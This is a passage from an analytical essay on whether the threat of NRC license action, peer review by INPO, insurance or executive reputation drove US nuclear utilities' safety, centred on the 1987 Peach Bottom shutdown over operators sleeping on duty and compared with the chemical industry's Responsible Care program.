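Utility executives had decided to create INPO before the Kemeny report came out, since the report refers to it as an existing body. By then the NRC had shown that it was willing to stop reactors by closing plants over the earthquake calculations, obtaining temporary shutdowns at other Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and ordering Unit 1 to stay shut. Executives could not have known then that Unit 1 would be idle for six years, so the length of that shutdown cannot explain why they founded INPO, although it may help explain why they kept supporting it.

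New rules could raise costs at every plant, including the best run, while losing a license would mainly threaten an owner whose own plant was in trouble. A well-run utility that feared new rules therefore had an obvious reason to help pay for INPO, which might prevent the next accident and the rules that would follow it. Fear for its own license gave it a weaker reason to pay for inspections of other companies' reactors.

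The events of 1979 blurred this distinction by giving utilities reason to fear for their licenses, or for licenses they had not yet received, because of what another utility had done. The NRC closed groups of plants that shared an engineering firm or a manufacturer, however well they were managed. After the accident it also issued no new operating licenses until February 1980, which hurt companies with reactors close to completion. The industry was relieved when the Kemeny Commission did not call for a moratorium on licensing.

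Whatever they thought of the NRC, utilities also had a practical reason to want an organization that would spread information about failures. Eighteen months before the accident, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had essentially the same failure as Unit 2. The shift supervisor worked out what was wrong and prevented any damage, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is highly critical of the NRC, argues that those operators could have made the accident a non-event by isolating the valve.

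Executives may have had different reasons for founding INPO than for later obeying it. The best-run companies could have created it because they feared new rules, while the worst-run companies followed its advice because they feared an NRC order. The founding is therefore fairly good evidence that utilities believed they shared a fate, but weak evidence for the strong version of the license thesis.

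### Liability, insurance and the opinion of other executives

Devanney offers a different explanation for INPO, based on the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed the law in 1957 to guarantee some compensation after a nuclear accident while limiting what the industry would have to pay. Under amendments of 1975, if claims exceed a plant's own liability insurance, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute, whichever plant had the accident. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and says that Three Mile Island made utilities realize they were insuring each other. He thinks plants would operate just as well if the NRC disappeared tomorrow, because INPO would make sure they did.

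Shared liability is hard to accept as an explanation for INPO's founding in 1979, because the sums were small. Each owner had to contribute at most $5 million per reactor for an accident, or about $22 million in today's money, which is around three weeks' sales for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. Claims from Three Mile Island stayed within the first layer of insurance, so the other owners paid nothing. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million per reactor in 1988, which gave utilities a much stronger financial interest in each other's safety, but INPO was then nearly nine years old. A utility in 1979 had more to lose from a long shutdown, or from a public backlash against nuclear power, than from its share of another company's liability.

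Property insurance is a more promising rival explanation. Utilities set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) in 1980, after the accident left the owner of Three Mile Island paying for replacement power without insurance. NEIL did not exist when executives decided to found INPO, so it cannot have been their motive. NEIL could still have made INPO's advice harder to ignore afterwards, because it uses INPO's ratings in setting premiums. Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

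He also repeats a story from the manager of a university research reactor, who was much more worried by his insurer's inspectors than by the NRC's. The reactor was not part of INPO. One reader who had been through inspections at a power plant replied that his colleagues would "bend over backwards to please INPO" but would fight the NRC when they thought they were right. These anecdotes suggest an inspector can be influential without the power to close a reactor. They don't show that the NRC could disappear without consequences, because everyone in them worked at a reactor the NRC could close.

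The insurance threat also depends partly on the license. The Price-Anderson Act makes liability coverage a condition of operating a large power reactor, and since the early 1980s the NRC has required owners to carry property insurance to pay for stabilizing and cleaning up a plant after an accident. A utility that lost its insurance over a dispute with INPO would therefore soon face action from the NRC. If Congress abolished the license, the insurer's threat would weaken too, so it is difficult to treat the two as independent pressures.

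It is harder to measure the judgment of other chief executives, who heard every plant's rating at INPO's annual conference. Utilities could be frank with each other then partly because most had their own service areas and did not compete for customers. At the Hoover Institution seminar with James Ellis, participants named competition, trade secrets and a lack of unity as obstacles to copying INPO in finance.

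A bad rating could raise an executive's premiums and embarrass him among his peers, and the problems behind it could bring in the NRC. If he fixed the plant, an observer could not tell from the repair which consequence had worried him most. To tell, the observer would need a case in which the pressures favored different actions, or in which one changed while the others stayed the same.

### Byron and the Tennessee Valley Authority

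Two cases from the mid-1980s were a little closer to revocation, because in each a utility lacked permission to run its reactors even though the NRC had not revoked any license.

In January 1984 a licensing board refused to grant an operating license for Byron, Commonwealth Edison's nearly finished plant in northern Illinois. The board had no confidence in the company's quality assurance, the system of checks meant to show that contractors had built the plant properly. No board had previously refused an operating license outright to a commercial plant so close to completion. The decision showed that a utility could be denied a license even after spending billions of dollars on a plant, and even if it owned more reactors than any other private utility, as Commonwealth Edison did.

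In May an NRC appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, including the results of a large program to reinspect the contractors' work. The licensing board approved the plant in October, and the NRC issued a low-power license at the end of that month. The company had to do the reinspection and defend it in a hearing before it could sell any electricity from the plant.

Byron shows the advantage of requiring permission in advance, because the company had to prove that the plant was fit to run. If the plant had already been licensed, the NRC would have had to justify an order to close it. The case is less informative about INPO's influence over operating plants, because the dispute concerned construction.

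In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, shut down all five of its licensed reactors. The three at Browns Ferry in Alabama were out of service by March, after a series of operating and management problems. In August TVA stopped the two at Sequoyah in Tennessee because it could not show that their electrical equipment would survive accident conditions. In September the NRC invoked its regulation on modifying, suspending or revoking licenses and demanded that TVA explain how it would correct the problems with its management and plants. TVA agreed not to restart the reactors until the NRC was satisfied, and in January 1986 it brought in Steven White, a retired admiral, to run its nuclear program.

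Sequoyah's reactors returned to service in 1988. In March 1989 the NRC still listed all three Browns Ferry units as in long-term shutdown, and the first did not restart until 1991. INPO was more than five years old when TVA's reactors shut down, and peer review had not kept TVA's problems from becoming that serious. The NRC's power clearly mattered after the shutdowns, because TVA could not decide for itself when to restart the reactors. The NRC's role in causing the shutdowns is less clear. TVA may have stopped Sequoyah because it expected an order, or because its own engineers could no longer vouch for the equipment.

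## 1984 to 1989: Peach Bottom, where peer review failed until the NRC closed the plant

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company (PECo) to shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. Unlike at Sequoyah, it is clear that the NRC stopped the reactors. By the time of the order, INPO had been warning PECo's top executives about the plant for more than two years.

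Peach Bottom had two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, each able to produce about 1,100 megawatts. PECo ran the plant and owned 42 percent of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. Three utilities in New Jersey and Delaware owned the rest.

INPO's dealings with a utility normally stay confidential. Its dealings with PECo became public because INPO's president, Zack Pate, described them in a letter to a committee of PECo's directors on January 11, 1988, and PECo's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC. The letter contains a chronology of 31 events. Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had given good warning, but he attached notes and letters written in 1985 and 1986, before the NRC closed the plant.

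### Two years of warnings

In December 1984 INPO evaluated Peach Bottom for the fourth time and found clear signs of decline. Its notes for the company's executives described managers and supervisors who would not confront or correct their staff. Plant managers believed their superiors might overrule them if they enforced high standards, so INPO was already identifying a problem at headquarters as well as at the plant.

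INPO returned in December 1985, earlier than its normal schedule. On January 3, 1986, Pate wrote to James Everett, PECo's chairman and chief executive, that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". The team had found, as in the year before, that managers spent too little time watching and coaching their staff. INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest rating. PECo's executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent Everett a special letter afterward.

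Peach Bottom went on producing electricity after receiving the 5, although the oil spill commission later described that grade as "triggering a shutdown". INPO's next step was to send a small team in April to check on progress.

In March 1986 operators starting up Unit 3 pulled out control rods in the wrong order. The rods absorb neutrons and hold back the nuclear reaction. Pate met Everett and Austin privately in Philadelphia on April 14. He was concerned about the mistake and about PECo's failure to train its operators on similar mistakes at other plants. INPO existed partly to spread such lessons.

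The NRC was just as unhappy. Its performance report of June 1986 described complacent operators and managers who cared more about formal compliance than about the causes of problems. The NRC fined PECo $200,000 over the control rods that month, according to its enforcement history of the plant. The agency's executive director, Victor Stello, wrote to Everett asking to see him and his senior officers in Washington. In early November, Stello and the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, met Everett privately in Atlanta.

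PECo did respond. Austin told the NRC that the company had started one improvement program in 1985 and a more comprehensive one after meeting with the agency in August 1986. PECo also put the manager of Limerick, its newer and better-rated plant, in charge of operating both plants, and it reorganized its nuclear management at the end of the year. INPO evaluated Peach Bottom again in October 1986, saw improvement in some areas and raised the rating to 4.

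### What the contract engineers reported

In late 1986 PECo hired six engineers from General Electric, the company that had designed the reactors, and put them on the operating shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them, and one crew would not let an engineer into the area around the controls.

The engineers told PECo's managers what they were seeing. When that changed nothing, they "blew the whistle", in the words of Pate's letter, by going to the NRC. The agency's regional office received the information on March 24, 1987, and Stello ordered the shutdown a week later.

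The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) summarized the first findings for other utilities. For at least five months, one or more of the control room staff had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Shift supervisors, superintendents and the managers above them either knew and condoned it or should have known. The Los Angeles Times reported an NRC official's testimony that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had once all dozed at the same time.

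Many of a reactor's safety systems start automatically, so a sleeping operator does not by himself cause an accident. But operators are there partly for the failures that those systems handle badly. At Three Mile Island, the outcome had depended on what the people in the control room understood and did in the first few hours.

### The order of March 31, 1987

The NRC gave PECo 36 hours to shut Unit 3. Unit 2 was already down for refueling, so the order stopped one running reactor and prevented another from restarting. As the NRC's *Modification of Requirements of Order* (1989) later restated the terms, PECo had to do three things:

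- keep both reactors in cold shutdown until the NRC said otherwise;
- describe how it would comply with all requirements while they were shut;
- submit a comprehensive plan for safe operation before proposing to restart either one.

Stello signed the order, and *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018) reproduces his legal reasoning. PECo's enforcement history and the new investigation showed that the company "knew or should have known" its operators were unwilling or unable to follow the rules, and that it had failed to correct them. The NRC therefore lacked reasonable assurance that PECo would run the plant safely. Stello concluded that continued operation was "an immediate threat to the public health and safety", which allowed the order to take effect immediately, before any hearing.

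PECo lost the use of two reactors because of how its people behaved and how its managers had dealt with them. The NRC did not allege that anything was broken, and Everett later told the commissioners that the plant had no serious equipment problems that would prevent a restart.

The agency also acted on incomplete evidence. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company (PECo)*, told the commissioners that the agency had confirmed the allegations only in the first phase of an investigation, and that its investigators did not send their report to the staff until December.

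Before 1987, the NRC had imposed milder sanctions on PECo but had never withdrawn its permission to run the plant. The agency fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 for breaking technical specifications. It also changed the plant's licenses through an *Order Modifying License Effective Immediately*, after learning in November 1983 that operators were shutting reactors down by rapidly inserting control rods one at a time.

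### A recovery plan that blamed the plant

Everett asked INPO for help in April 1987, and INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise PECo. But PECo sent its recovery plan to the NRC on August 7 without properly reviewing it with the panel.

The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists the four root causes the plan named: poor leadership by plant management, delay in training replacement operators, a station culture that had not adapted to changing nuclear requirements, and corporate management's slowness to recognize how serious the problems had become. The plan thus admitted that headquarters had reacted slowly to the plant's problems, but not that it had caused them.

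Pate disagreed. On August 28 he told the committee of directors that the plan contained many useful steps and "may well lead to NRC approval to restart". But he did not expect the improvements to last, because PECo's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. INPO was asking for more than it thought the NRC would require.

PECo's main evidence that the fault lay at Peach Bottom, and not at headquarters, was that the same headquarters ran Limerick, which had good ratings. In his later letter, Pate replied that Limerick was the exception that needed explaining. New plants had done well at every utility that already ran older ones, he wrote, because the utility sent its best people to the new plant. His argument is plausible, but it means that good results at a new plant could never have counted in headquarters' favor.

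The two sides disagreed about what PECo's consultant, the Management Analysis Company, had found. On September 10, Austin told Pate that the consultant had reported that the problems were unique to Peach Bottom. The next day the consultant's president told Pate that the problems came from the corporate organization, and that he had made this clear to Everett and Austin weeks earlier. Pate took the episode as another sign that PECo's executives could not face the problem, though he did not accuse anyone of lying. Also on September 11, a senior NRC official telephoned a member of the industry panel to complain that the plan blamed everything on the operators.

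PECo's executives heard about the call that day but did not change their argument. The NRC's *Briefing on the Status of Peach Bottom* (1987) is the transcript of their September 14 appearance before the commissioners. Everett called the shutdown "the most devastating event in my career with the company" and said the most serious problem was poor leadership at the plant. Austin said the deficiencies were "site specific" and cited the consultant in support.

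Zech told them that sloppy management was to blame and the plant would not restart anytime soon. His spokesman called it "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Pate wrote that Austin afterwards told a panel member the reaction was about what he had expected and was one of the necessary hurdles.

On October 8 the NRC stopped reviewing the plan. The agency told PECo that the company had not dealt with its past inability to find and fix its own problems, or shown how its proposed actions would address the causes it had named.

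### Pate's letter to the directors

INPO evaluated Peach Bottom again in September 1987, almost six months into the shutdown. Many of the problems it had found in 1984, 1985 and 1986 were still there, and the plant's rating fell back to 5.

PECo announced a reorganization on October 9. When INPO's team presented more criticisms at the end of the month, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganized. Pate was not impressed by a reorganization that mostly moved the same people into new positions. In November another INPO team found widespread maintenance problems that had little to do with sleeping operators.

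By December INPO was hearing that the behavior in the control room had been worse than PECo had admitted. It asked to see the company's internal investigation, and PECo refused. Pate telephoned Austin and, after a long conversation, got permission for one INPO manager to read the material at PECo's headquarters. The manager found about seven inches of interview records and no written summary. One or more witnesses had described these incidents:

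- the control room had fewer people in it than the license required;
- everyone in the control room was asleep;
- licensed operators played video games and had rubber-band and paper-ball fights;
- a radioactive-waste operator slept on a table under a coat.

PECo had given the NRC the findings of the same investigation in August. INPO, which had been advising the company on its recovery since April, had to wait until December 10 and argue for access. A company that withholds information from the NRC risks its operating license, but INPO can do little more than object.

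Pate's letter of January 11 went to Robert Harrison, who chaired the directors' committee on nuclear oversight. Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but put overall responsibility on corporate management. PECo had removed shift superintendents, operators and the plant manager from their jobs, while apparently nobody at headquarters had suffered consequences. Pate warned that operators would conclude they were scapegoats. He recommended bringing in enough outside talent to change the company's culture and said hiring a single senior outsider, as PECo planned, would not be enough.

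He also asked that copies go to every director, the plant's co-owners, the insurer NEIL, and the NRC's chairman, executive director and regional administrator. Between them, these recipients could replace PECo's executives, insure the plant or let it restart, none of which INPO could do.

Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29. He wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues". He also wrote that he, Everett and the senior nuclear managers accepted full responsibility for the company's inadequate response to the NRC's and INPO's criticisms.

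### The executives who left

Austin was the first to leave. Three Mile Island Alert dates his resignation to February 3, 1988, after the INPO letter became public and five days after he signed the cover letter, but the NRC's safety evaluation groups his departure with the other changes in March.

On March 7 Everett announced his successor after a special meeting of the board, according to the Philadelphia Electric Company's *PE Elects President and Top Nuclear Officer* (1988). Joseph Paquette, who had left PECo two years earlier for Consumers Power, would return as president and chief operating officer on March 14. Everett would retire after the annual meeting on April 13, and Paquette would then become chairman and chief executive.

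Corbin McNeill took over the nuclear program as executive vice president. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) noted that he had been at PECo on loan from Public Service Electric and Gas, one of Peach Bottom's co-owners. John Kemper, the senior vice president he replaced, moved to the construction of Limerick's second reactor.

In April PECo sent the NRC a revised recovery plan. According to the agency's safety evaluation, the revision responded to the new management and to some of INPO's recommendations. The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1988) called this plan comprehensive and said it came only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations".

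The timing suggests that Pate's letter hastened the changes in top management. Everett and Austin had kept their jobs for nine months after the shutdown order, and both were on their way out within nine weeks of the letter. But the plant was already shut when Pate wrote to the directors, at growing expense to their shareholders. He had sent Everett much the same criticisms in January 1986, when the reactors were running, and both executives had stayed. Pate did not send the directors such a letter in 1986, so it is hard to know how they would have responded then.

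### Fines for the company and its operators

In August 1988 the NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine for PECo, the largest in the agency's history. The previous record was $900,000, for a loss of cooling water at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 current and former operators, the first it had proposed for individual operators. Three others were cited but not fined, according to Lochbaum. PECo decided not to contest its penalty, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported.

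The NRC licenses reactor operators individually, separately from the plant, and it considered revoking the Peach Bottom operators' licenses. It decided against this because the operators had been candid, completed a retraining program and had valuable experience, and because their managers bore much of the blame. PECo had already removed the shift superintendents from licensed work, which ended their licenses automatically.

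PECo's fine was small compared with the cost of the shutdown, as the NRC's staff knew. They wrote that the shutdown order and its cost should already have sent a clear message to PECo and every other utility, and they wanted the fine to add to the deterrent.

### Restart, and what the outage cost

The NRC accepted PECo's plan in October 1988 and inspected the results in February 1989. On April 17 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant restart. PECo had replaced the high-backed chairs in the control room with less comfortable ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, 24 of the plant's 39 control room operators had been there at the time of the shutdown.

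The agency restored full use of the licenses in stages. On April 26 it allowed Unit 2 to run at up to 35 percent power so that PECo could show its changes worked in an operating plant. Lochbaum dates the end of the outage to May 22 for Unit 2 and December 11 for Unit 3, 783 and 986 days after the order.

The Los Angeles Times reported that the outage had cost PECo about $250 million (roughly $650 million in today's money) by the time of the restart vote. This figure, the best available for the company's costs, covers plant modifications, replacement power and PECo's share of the fine. If that share matched its 42 percent stake in the plant, PECo paid $525,000 of the fine, or about 0.2 percent of the $250 million.

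Other figures are roughly consistent with the $250 million. PECo reported shutdown costs of $58 million for 1987, or a little over $6 million for each month after the order. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) put the cost of replacement power at $5.85 million for April 1987 alone, and a newspaper report collected by Three Mile Island Alert put it at $5 million a month that October. At those rates, replacement power would account for about half of the $250 million.

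The estimate leaves out the co-owners' losses, the months after April 1989, and the income that PECo's managers might have earned by running the plant better. It also includes some costs that the order did not cause. Unit 2 was already being refueled, and PECo used the shutdown to replace Unit 3's main cooling pipes. That job lasted from October 1987 until July 1988 and would have required a long outage in any case.

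PECo's shareholders probably bore most of the loss. Pennsylvania law barred utilities from charging customers for the extra energy costs of an outage caused by unreasonable or imprudent management. In July 1987 PECo said it would not seek to recover replacement power costs "whose sole and proximate cause was the NRC Order". The law made the order more frightening than it would have been in a state where the regulator let utilities pass on such costs, so the NRC's power over a license was more useful to INPO in Pennsylvania.

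### What INPO and the NRC missed

INPO had correctly identified weak supervision, low standards and poor accountability, all of which make sleeping on duty easier, but it had not found the sleeping itself. According to the order, the sleeping had been going on since at least the end of October 1986. INPO's team was at the plant that month and presented its results, along with the better rating, on November 12.

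INPO visits were badly suited to finding such conduct because the plant knew the team was coming. Operators who would sleep in front of a colleague might stay awake in front of 20 evaluators. INPO also depended on the company to be honest between visits. Pate wrote that conditions before the shutdown had been worse than PECo's managers had told either INPO or the industry panel. The six engineers saw more because they worked the shifts for months.

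The NRC did not do much better, although it had inspectors stationed at the plant. One night in June 1985, an inspector saw a Unit 3 operator sitting at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had only been trying to make the inspector think he was asleep. The NRC met with the company about the incident, and the operator kept his license. The agency did not discover how common sleeping on duty was until the engineers' report almost two years later.

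Thomas Murley, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, described the 1985 incident to Maryland's members of Congress in February 1988. The agency released his statement with a memo by its regional lawyer, *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987). Gutierrez wrote that a PECo lawyer had passed on a claim that an operator twice had to wake an NRC inspector. The claim had gone through several people before it reached the NRC, so it is weak evidence that the inspector was asleep.

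INPO and the NRC both understood that Peach Bottom had a management problem, and neither knew the worst of it. The difference was that once the NRC found out, it could stop the reactor in 36 hours.

### What moved PECo

Peach Bottom is strong evidence that peer review can fail when a company's executives will not accept criticism. INPO gave the plant its worst rating, wrote to the chief executive, met him in private and came back ahead of schedule. Every other chief executive in the industry could learn the plant's rating. Operators still slept on duty despite the improvement programs that followed.

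Insurance did not solve the problem either. Since November 1984 PECo had authorized INPO to send NEIL its evaluation report on each of the company's reactors, so the insurer could have known how bad things were. Yet Pate's chronology records no action by NEIL before the shutdown. NEIL may have raised PECo's premiums without Pate mentioning it, but any increase did not fix the plant's problems before the NRC closed it.

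The case is weaker evidence that the license threat works than it first appears, because the NRC's power to close Peach Bottom was not enough by itself to make PECo follow INPO's advice. The NRC could have closed the plant at any time in 1985 or 1986, and its chairman had complained to Everett in person. PECo's executives had also watched Three Mile Island Unit 1, in the same state, stay shut until October 1985. Everett and Austin may not have believed that the agency would close a plant with working equipment, or they may have thought that their improvement programs were succeeding, as INPO's better rating suggested. PECo changed its leadership only after the NRC had closed the plant.

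Even after the order, PECo spent five months on a plan that left headquarters largely alone, and it defended that plan to the commissioners. INPO supplied the diagnosis the plan lacked. The NRC was reaching a similar conclusion and might eventually have forced the same changes, but Pate gave the directors INPO's diagnosis before the NRC rejected the plan, and he pressed harder than the agency did for new people at the top. The NRC could keep the plant shut until PECo produced a better plan, and INPO had executives and advisers who knew what that plan should include.

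INPO and the NRC disagreed on one point. Pate complained that PECo was creating too many groups to check on its managers from outside the normal chain of command. He thought this would undermine managers who needed to take charge, and that PECo was using what it believed the NRC wanted as "a crutch". The plan the NRC accepted still included a review board with outside executives, a nuclear committee of directors and a larger quality assurance department. PECo seems to have given more weight to the NRC, which controlled the restart, but the evidence is modest because Pate himself thought some of these groups were appropriate or even necessary.

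INPO had also not used all of its own powers before the shutdown. Pate's chronology includes no appeal to the directors, the co-owners or the insurer before March 1987, and no threat to suspend PECo's membership. Peach Bottom therefore shows that INPO's usual methods failed against a stubborn company, but not that INPO could never have succeeded without the NRC.

The order concentrated PECo's attention on the faults it named. The NRC's performance report for the shutdown period found real progress in operations, maintenance and engineering, but it also found that security had worsened and that PECo had failed to supervise its security contractor. In March 1989 NRC inspectors told a visiting commissioner, James Curtiss, that PECo might be giving most of its attention to the operators at the expense of other programs.

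Twenty years after the order, Peach Bottom's security guards were caught sleeping on duty. A guard had filmed his colleagues, and a New York television station broadcast the videos in September 2007. The NRC issued a "White" finding, which Lochbaum compared to a bad report card. It did not close the plant or fine Exelon, which by then ran the plant and owned part of it. Lochbaum argued that managers had tolerated sleeping in both cases and that the NRC could not have been right both times. The comparison is not exact, because the guards were waiting in a ready room while the operators were responsible for running reactors. But a utility executive who remembered 1987 could no longer be sure that the NRC would respond that way again.

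## 1990 to 2024: explaining and testing the effect of the license threat

When utility executives decide whether to pay for an expensive repair, they have to guess how likely the NRC is to close the plant if they do nothing. Two books from the early 1990s explain why that guess might matter. Researchers later tested parts of both explanations, mostly in other industries.

### The pyramid of sanctions

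In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, describe a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, because regulators settle most problems by talking. Above it come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, license suspension and, at the tip, license revocation. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company resists, and comes back down if it cooperates. Companies know that continued resistance can end in revocation, so few disputes should get far above the base.

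On this account, the most severe sanction makes the milder ones work, even if the regulator hardly ever uses it. But the pyramid also needs intermediate sanctions. No company would believe that a regulator would revoke its license over a neglected checklist, so an agency that could only warn or revoke could do little to deter ordinary violations.

The NRC's measures roughly fit the pyramid, but its fines were too small to serve as much of a middle tier. Confirmatory action letters partly filled that gap.

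Ayres and Braithwaite drew a similar pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and direct government command near the top. An industry that regulates itself badly can expect the state to take over the regulating. INPO belongs at the base of this pyramid, and the threat behind it would include new rules for every plant as well as the closure of a single plant.

### Rees's explanation of INPO

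Joseph Rees gave more weight to what utility executives thought of each other. The title of his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) echoes a speech by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Rees called INPO's system "communitarian regulation", in which utilities developed a shared idea of how a responsible operator behaves and pressed each other to live up to it.

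At INPO's annual conference, executives with top-rated plants "puff up and get a big smile on their face", according to a chief executive who called the method "management by embarrassment". Two Stanford economists, Taylor and Wolak (2012), quote him from Rees's book in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*.

Embarrassment worked better in private. INPO at first sent its evaluation reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found the wording guarded, because chief executives were nervous about how a blunt report could hurt them. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, its former head, said that discussions became more candid.

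Rees thought peer pressure was only part of the explanation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) quotes a later article in which he called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". On this view, most utilities follow INPO out of pride and shared norms, and the NRC deals with the few that don't.

King and Lenox also write that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one of these cases the NRC later ordered a shutdown. If that plant was Peach Bottom, INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the order followed a report from contract engineers.

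The pyramid lends support to the strong version of the license thesis, while Rees's explanation is closer to the weaker one.

### When the threat pays for a repair

Suppose a repair costs F. If the utility puts it off, there is a probability p that the NRC will close the plant for T days, at a loss of d per day. The expected loss from waiting is p × d × T, so the threat alone justifies the repair when:

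p > F / (dT)

Suppose a repair costs $60 million and a shutdown would cost $1 million a day for 750 days, or $750 million in total. Even an executive who cares only about money should pay for the repair if he thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 8 percent (60 divided by 750).

Avoiding a fine of $1.25 million, the amount the NRC proposed for Peach Bottom, could not justify this repair, because even a certain fine would be only 2 percent of the repair's cost.

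The length of the shutdown matters as much as its probability. This table keeps the same repair and the same daily loss, and uses the lengths of some earlier shutdown orders:

| Length of shutdown | Example | Probability above which the repair pays |
|---|---|---|
| 72 days | Maine Yankee, 1979 | 83 percent |
| 162 days | Surry 1, 1979 | 37 percent |
| 750 days | Illustration above | 8 percent |
| 2,158 days | Three Mile Island Unit 1, 1979 to 1985 | 3 percent |

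The formula omits the utility's other gains from the repair. If fewer breakdowns and lower insurance premiums are worth $40 million, the expected loss from the license threat only has to cover the remaining $20 million, and a probability of just under 3 percent is enough. If they are worth $60 million or more, the repair pays for itself and the license is irrelevant. The strong version of the license thesis therefore assumes that many of INPO's recommendations cost utilities far more than they bring in, while the weaker version assumes that most of them come close to paying for themselves.

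The probability p also has two parts, since the NRC must first learn of the problem and then decide to close the plant. If each step has a 25 percent chance, p is about 6 percent, too low to justify the $60 million repair. INPO can raise p without legal power of its own, because it shares some of its findings with the NRC.

### Whether utilities should believe the threat

Closing a reactor also hurts people who had nothing to do with the fault. Customers may have to pay more for electricity, and a region with little spare capacity may run short of power. A regulator that weighs these costs will close a plant only if the accident it might prevent is bad enough and likely enough. If executives expect the regulator to back down, p falls toward zero, and it no longer matters how much a shutdown would cost them.

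Edwin Triner, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, saw this problem in 1974. He warned his boss that "patterns of excessive tolerance" would make strong action harder once the country depended on many more reactors. *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (Lochbaum, 2006), a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes Triner's letter and describes cases in which the NRC seems to have put electricity or money ahead of safety.

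In August 1982 the NRC ordered Southern California Edison to strengthen Unit 1 of its San Onofre plant against earthquakes before restarting it. Two years later California's utility regulator ruled that the company could no longer charge customers for the reactor unless it was back in service by the end of the year. The company lobbied the NRC, which allowed a restart that November even though the company had not complied with the order. The NRC's general counsel had suggested that the legal reasoning for the restart would probably not survive an appeal. The cost of the shutdown put pressure on the NRC as well as the company.

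The New York Power Authority owned two reactors, FitzPatrick and Indian Point 3. FitzPatrick was shut from November 1991 until January 1993 while the company dealt with many management and maintenance problems. According to Lochbaum, the NRC knew that Indian Point 3 had the same problems but let it run until FitzPatrick restarted. He concluded that the agency had put the company's generating capacity first. The timing fits his conclusion, but it is indirect evidence of the NRC's motives.

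The NRC also kept the two Dresden reactors in Illinois on its list of troubled plants for seven and a half years, but neither had a year-long outage in that time. Every other reactor that spent at least three years on the list had one.

The NRC did sometimes close plants despite the cost to the public, most clearly in March 1979, when it ordered five reactors to shut down. Its commissioners do not set electricity prices and would get much of the blame for an accident, so closing a plant is probably easier for them than for an official who must also keep power cheap. A threat to suspend a license is also more credible than a threat to revoke it, because the region can expect to get its reactor back.

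### Responsible Care, a program without sanctions

The American chemical industry is a test of peer pressure backed by almost no sanctions. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, after an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and while the American public's opinion of the industry was worsening.

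Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to have, for example, a program for reducing waste, but set no target for the reduction. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member.

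King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

The researchers added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much a facility of that size in that branch of the industry would normally emit that year. The gap between actual and predicted emissions showed whether a facility was dirtier or cleaner than others like it.

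The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than the rest. They also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, a method that compares each firm or facility with itself over time. That method could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it relied on little data. The safest reading is that membership did not make companies improve faster.

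The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the period. Non-members cut emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Cunningham (1994), an Australian study in *Policing Pollution*, had already found that Responsible Care suffered from collective-action problems, which arise when a company can benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing its part.

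The results show that peer pressure can fail when a company has little to lose. They don't show that a license would have fixed the problem, because the sample included no similar program with sanctions. King and Lenox proposed that INPO may have done better because of the NRC, but they did not test this, and they noted that INPO had fewer members, which competed less with each other. INPO also sent teams to inspect plants, whereas chemical companies graded themselves, so the lack of inspectors may have hurt Responsible Care as much as the lack of a sanction.

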